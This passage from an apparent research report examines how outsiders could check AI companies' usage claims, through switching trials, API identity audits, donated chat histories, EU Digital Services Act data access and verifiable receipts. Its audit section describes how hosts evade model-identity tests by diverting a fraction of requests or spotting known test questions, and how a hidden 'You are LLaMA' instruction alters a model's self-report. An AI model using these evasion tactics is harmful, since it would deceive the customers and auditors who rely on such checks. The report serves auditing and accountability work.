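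Volunteers are unlikely to be typical. The Prolific sample was better educated and had higher incomes than US adults overall, and may have cared more about small payments. Two-thirds of its Bing users gave loyalty rewards as a reason for using Bing. Researchers can reweight a sample by age or income, but not by willingness to install an extension. Users of smaller services are also hard to find. Ipsos found that 31% of US adults had used ChatGPT in the past week but only 3% had used Claude. Researchers would therefore have to ask more than 13,000 adults to find 400 Claude users, and not all of those 400 would be subscribers.

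Researchers could also include free users by buying subscriptions for a random sample of them and randomly assigning variants within that sample. Everyone would have the same plan, so the comparison between variants wouldn't depend on who had chosen to pay.

A company can also retire a model before a trial ends. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5.6 on December 23, 2026, so a four-week trial would have had to start by November 25, within weeks of the announcement.

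### The nearest trials

Several studies have asked people to use a chatbot for weeks, but for purposes other than measuring preference. In the five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers encouraged 89 people to use one of four commercial chatbots for emotional support while 60 others carried on as usual. An even split would put about 22 people on each chatbot. The margin of error for any share near 50% would then be about 21 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the chatbots.

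Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages. That is more than twice the number a basic switching experiment needs. They varied the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, but not the model.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial with a similar design, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Beforehand, they said whether they would choose an AI, a person or both for conversations about personal issues. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but assigned use changed people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. A switching experiment would probably change some preferences in the same way, so the group that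 chooses without a trial period is needed to measure how much the trial period changed them.

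## Outside checks on a company's usage claims

Recruiting users and paying them to switch shows what people would choose, but it doesn't verify a company's claim about what its users actually chose, such as OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know which model answered each request, how many people picked that model and how many had the option. Outsiders have become good at testing which model answered, at least on services where developers' programs can send requests to a model through an API. They have much weaker tools for counting people.

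### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Many firms rent out access to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A host can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, or by swapping in a smaller one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical test. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the host's endpoint (the address where it serves the model) and to a trusted copy of the same model, about ten times each because answers vary. The test then counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same token in the same position:

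distance = average matches within the trusted answers + average matches within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trusted answers match in 6 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but a trusted answer and an endpoint answer match in only 4. The distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4, whereas for identical models it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could produce a distance of 4, the auditor shuffles all the answers, splits them into two new groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the endpoint fails the test.

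In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across cases. Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, and 11 failed. Some of the 11 differed more from Meta's model than a completely different model would have.

A failed test shows that the two sets of answers differ but not why. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has one for GPT-6 or Fable, so the closest substitutes are the company's own API and answers saved earlier.

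### Hosts that cheat only some of the time

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host that expects an audit can evade it by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and using the advertised model only for those. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changes the answer. Classifiers trained to spot quantised models from their text did no better than random guessing.

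Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word was, are stronger evidence, but a company can stop providing them. Anthropic's API did not supply them when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. Where they are available, monitoring is cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months that found 37 suspected changes the hosts had not announced. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details.

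*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for hosts that use a different model for only some requests. The auditor runs the claimed model and measures how improbable each of the host's answers is under that model. Honest hosts use different settings, such as more randomness or a standing instruction, which shift the scores of all the answers together. The method therefore adjusts for the shift across the batch, then counts the answers that still stand out by more than three standard deviations. The host fails if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

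When a host swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests, the method had a median 99% chance of catching it across 16 combinations of models and request types. It wrongly accused each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. On short answers, model equality testing caught no swaps after TokenRhythm recalibrated it to tolerate honest settings. But with ordinary user requests, *API-TAIL* almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. An older release is one of the substitutes a host would be most tempted to use. The method also needs the model's files, so it can't audit ChatGPT.

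### When the model's files are secret

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test resellers of closed models. The method asks the official API obscure factual questions and keeps those it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. A reseller fails if its answers to these questions differ too often from the official ones. In one comparison of four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. The method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

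The same answers give an estimate of how many requests the reseller diverts:

share diverted = (reseller's mismatch rate − official mismatch rate) / (substitute's mismatch rate − official mismatch rate)

If the official API's new answers differ from its recorded ones 10% of the time, the substitute's differ from them 50% of the time and the reseller's 20%, then the reseller is diverting (20 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 25%, of requests. This estimate would also be useful for studying a router, but the formula assumes that requests are diverted at random. A router that diverts distressed conversations, or simple ones, would treat trivia questions differently from other requests, so the estimate would not describe its overall traffic.

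*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models say "lavender", but one that says "petrichor" tends to keep saying it. The method adds 0.1 to each answer's count so that no answer is treated as impossible. If one model said "petrichor" in six of eight earlier trials and another never did, a new "petrichor" favours the first model by 6.1 to 0.1, or 61 to 1. Using forty such answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

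Parikh spent $7.20 testing 96 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 92 matched the advertised model. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4: its responses identified it as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. A second mismatch was consistent with the advertised model running with reasoning turned off, and the other two remain unexplained. Unofficial resellers did much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three of them, and 11 failed an identity check.

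These tests can't verify a lab's claims about its own models, because the lab supplies the reference they compare against. An outsider can show that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API behave differently, or that one of them has changed since last month. If OpenAI had served a weaker GPT-6 Astra than it claimed in both places from the first day, the tests would not detect it.

### One name, many services

Even when endpoints serve the model they claim to, they can differ in speed, price and answers. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that all serve gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The fastest produced 2,988 tokens a second and the slowest 248. Prices differed threefold, and scores on a mathematics competition differed by 12.5 points. In Parikh's audit, 18 endpoints matched their claimed model but answered differently from other hosts of it, in some cases because the hosts had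 different reasoning settings.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that what people use is a combination of model, host, price, speed, capacity, reliability and date. If use of a model falls on OpenRouter, the cause may be a slow host rather than the model itself. Hidden instructions are also part of the combination, and Parikh found signs of them in the bills, where a one-line question counted as 1,247 input tokens for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 12 for GPT-4o.

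### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, days after GPT-6 Astra came out, users complained that OpenAI had weakened it. A post on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that Chinese-speaking users seemed worst affected and that many believed ChatGPT was sending their requests to low-end models. It recommended a web page that gives Astra three random challenges and guesses which model is answering from patterns in the "random" numbers it picks. OpenAI released an update the same day, which some users said had helped.

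An identity test could settle the complaint that ChatGPT was using a different model, but not the way people were running it. Suppose the web page wrongly reports a weaker model 5% of the time. If 1,000 people try it, about 50 will get an alarming result even if OpenAI has diverted nobody, and those people are the most likely to post about it. Single answers can also mislead because they vary between runs. In the tests of the logged-out ChatGPT site for *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, the top product recommendation changed across six identical runs for four of six prompts.

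Comparisons across languages can also mislead. In the same tests, answers to a question about accounting software asked from Oslo mentioned the Norwegian supplier Fiken in all six runs in Norwegian, but in only one of six in English. Someone who compares Astra's Chinese answers with its English ones could easily mistake this kind of difference for a weaker model.

In a proper test, researchers would first record how Astra typically answers through OpenAI's API, in both languages. They would then ask the same questions at the same hours in the accounts of people who had complained and of a random sample of other subscribers. If the first group's answers matched a smaller model and the second group's matched Astra, the complaint would be right. ChatGPT's hidden instructions would make the matching somewhat less accurate, since adding an instruction lowered Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 16 points.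 To show that Astra had got worse since its launch, researchers would also need answers from launch week, because detecting a change takes an earlier baseline (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

Even if every account matched Astra, the users could still be right that quality had fallen. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), a secondary account, describes two such cases from that spring. Anthropic traced a drop in Opus 4.7's coding performance to an instruction limiting the text it wrote between steps to 25 words, and OpenAI traced one in GPT-5.5 to two bugs. Neither company had swapped the model. Steady usage wouldn't have refuted the complaints either. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) explains that the team behind its coding tool Codex investigated similar reports even though usage and the main product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a problem.

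### Counting people with donated histories

Outsiders can estimate how many people use a model by asking users for their chat histories. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT lets users export theirs in files that have in the past labelled each reply with a model name. A small program on the user's own computer could remove the text of the conversations and send researchers only the dates and model names. Researchers could then estimate both how many people used GPT-4o on a typical day and how many used it every day, since OpenAI's phrase "each day" could mean either.

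The difficulty is that 0.1% is a tiny share. Suppose researchers obtain histories from 3,000 randomly drawn ChatGPT users and none of them chose GPT-4o. The highest true share that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = 0.0998%

or about 0.1%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of people.) So even the most favourable result a panel of 3,000 could give OpenAI would only just support its figure. If the figure were exactly right, the panel would contain three GPT-4o users on average. Finding exactly three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.29%. If the true share were 0.2%, the panel would still contain three or fewer about 15% of the time.

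A panel that size could expose a claim that was wrong by a factor of ten. Telling a share of 0.2% from one of 0.1% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 people, and estimating a 0.1% share to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000.

Studying only subscribers works far better, since only they could choose. At the 2% rate worked out earlier, which assumes that 5% of users pay, a random sample of 3,000 subscribers would include about 60 who picked GPT-4o on a given day, and the estimate would be accurate to within half a percentage point. Finding those subscribers would be expensive, because based on Ipsos's survey, researchers would have to contact about 190,000 US adults to reach 3,000 who pay.

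In practice, outside checks would rely on volunteers, and a small difference in who is willing to volunteer can greatly distort the estimate of a small share. If GPT-4o's admirers were three times as likely as other users to donate their chat histories, a true share of 0.1% would look like 0.3%, however many people took part. A difference that large is quite possible, given the size of the #keep4o campaign.

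A company can make data donation useless while still giving users a copy of their data. It could leave model names out of the export, or record the model the user picked when a different one wrote the reply. An export also doesn't show which models the user could choose from that day, so researchers would need screenshots or a browser extension to record them.

### What European law gives researchers

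The strongest legal route is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Researchers apply through a national regulator, which for OpenAI would be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules on how to apply took effect on October 29, 2025.

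ChatGPT is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, but at the start of 2026 the Commission was still assessing the case. The duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation. OpenAI's figure is only for search, and a designation limited to search might leave out most of the conversations in which people chose GPT-4o for companionship.

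The purpose of the request also matters, because Article 40 is for research on "systemic risks", which include harm to public health, minors and mental well-being. A request to check OpenAI's 0.1% figure would probably fail, but a study of what happened to emotionally attached users when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o would have a much better chance and would need the same counts.

If a company doesn't have the requested data, or releasing them would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request, and it has to propose an alternative. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A company can avoid disclosure more easily by never keeping the data. If OpenAI didn't record which subscribers had GPT-4o in their menus, a request under Article 40 can't reveal how many did.

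### Records that outsiders could check

A company that wants people to believe its figures can keep records that let outsiders check them. For chatbots, most of the ideas below are still proposals, although versions of several exist elsewhere.

| Record | Does it exist? | What it would leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| User totals and exposure counts | EU law requires totals from online platforms; counts for each model are a proposal | Whether the counts are true |
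| A retirement rule announced in advance | Proposal | Whether the company hid the model from users |
| A random slice of the log, with propensities | Proposal for chatbots; one retailer has published such a log | Whether the company left rows out |
| Signed receipts naming the model | The technology exists; proposal for ChatGPT and its rivals | How many people wanted the model |
| An independent auditor | EU law requires one for designated platforms, to check compliance with the Act; proposal for usage claims | Whatever the company keeps outside the audit |

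The easiest improvement is for companies to state their usage claims more fully. OpenAI could have said how many subscribers chose GPT-4o on an average January day and how many had it in their menu. Companies keep such numbers secret because they reveal how many people pay. Li, He and colleagues, who work for a company that routes requests, withheld raw request counts because their logs include customer-sensitive records. They published relative volumes and wrote that a full release should give the denominator and margin of error for every headline figure. A chat company could publish the share of subscribers with access who chose each variant, with a margin of error, without disclosing how many subscribers it has.

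If a company published its rule for retiring a variant in advance, it could not choose its measure after seeing the usage numbers. For example, it might announce in January that it will withdraw a variant if, on an average day over the next eight weeks, fewer than 1% of the subscribers who can select it do so. The rule would also have to fix the variant's place in the menu, or the company could push usage below 1% by making the variant hard to find. Researchers already set thresholds in advance, as the *API-TAIL* team did before scoring any real answers. Fans could try to keep a variant available by selecting it every day, but if 20 million subscribers had access, 200,000 of them would have to select it on an average day to reach 1%.

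A published slice of the log would let outsiders redo the company's calculations. The retailer in the table, the Japanese fashion company ZOZO, released a log of its recommendations in 2020 with the probability of each one. A chat company could do the same for requests it assigned at random. Each row would list the user's plan, the variants on offer, the probability of choosing each variant, the one that answered and the user's reaction. If the company always released 10,000 rows, rivals couldn't infer its total traffic from the number of rows. With that many rows, a share of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

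To protect privacy, the company would have to leave out the conversations, but plan, country and time of day together can still identify someone. The usual remedy is to suppress any group smaller than about 20 people. If 0.1% of users use GPT-4o, a random sample of 10,000 would include only about ten of them, and this rule would remove them all. The company could keep GPT-4o users in the data by sampling extra people who had access to the model and stating how many it added.

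A signed receipt would come with each reply and name the model that wrote it. If the company signs the receipt itself, the receipt proves only what the company said, though the company would be embarrassed if an identity test later contradicted it. Cai and colleagues point to a stronger version using trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which program they are running. The receipt would then carry a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files but doesn't reveal what is in them. Apple uses a similar idea to protect privacy in Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its devices. The devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has publicly logged. For the large chat services, the obstacles are the cost of the special hardware and the companies' reluctance to reveal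 how often they change models.

Users own their receipts, so they could donate them instead of their conversations. That would fix the weakest part of a donated history, which is the company's own label for the model.

An independent auditor could inspect the raw logs under a duty of confidentiality, which protects privacy and trade secrets better than publication does. American newspapers and their advertisers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations in 1914 for a similar purpose, because advertisers didn't trust publishers' sales figures. The public then has to trust the auditor, and a company that pays its auditor and decides what the audit covers can keep awkward questions out of it. The auditor could also run a check that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, by opening a few hundred ordinary accounts, choosing the model on days the company doesn't know about, and seeing whether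 every choice appears in the company's count.
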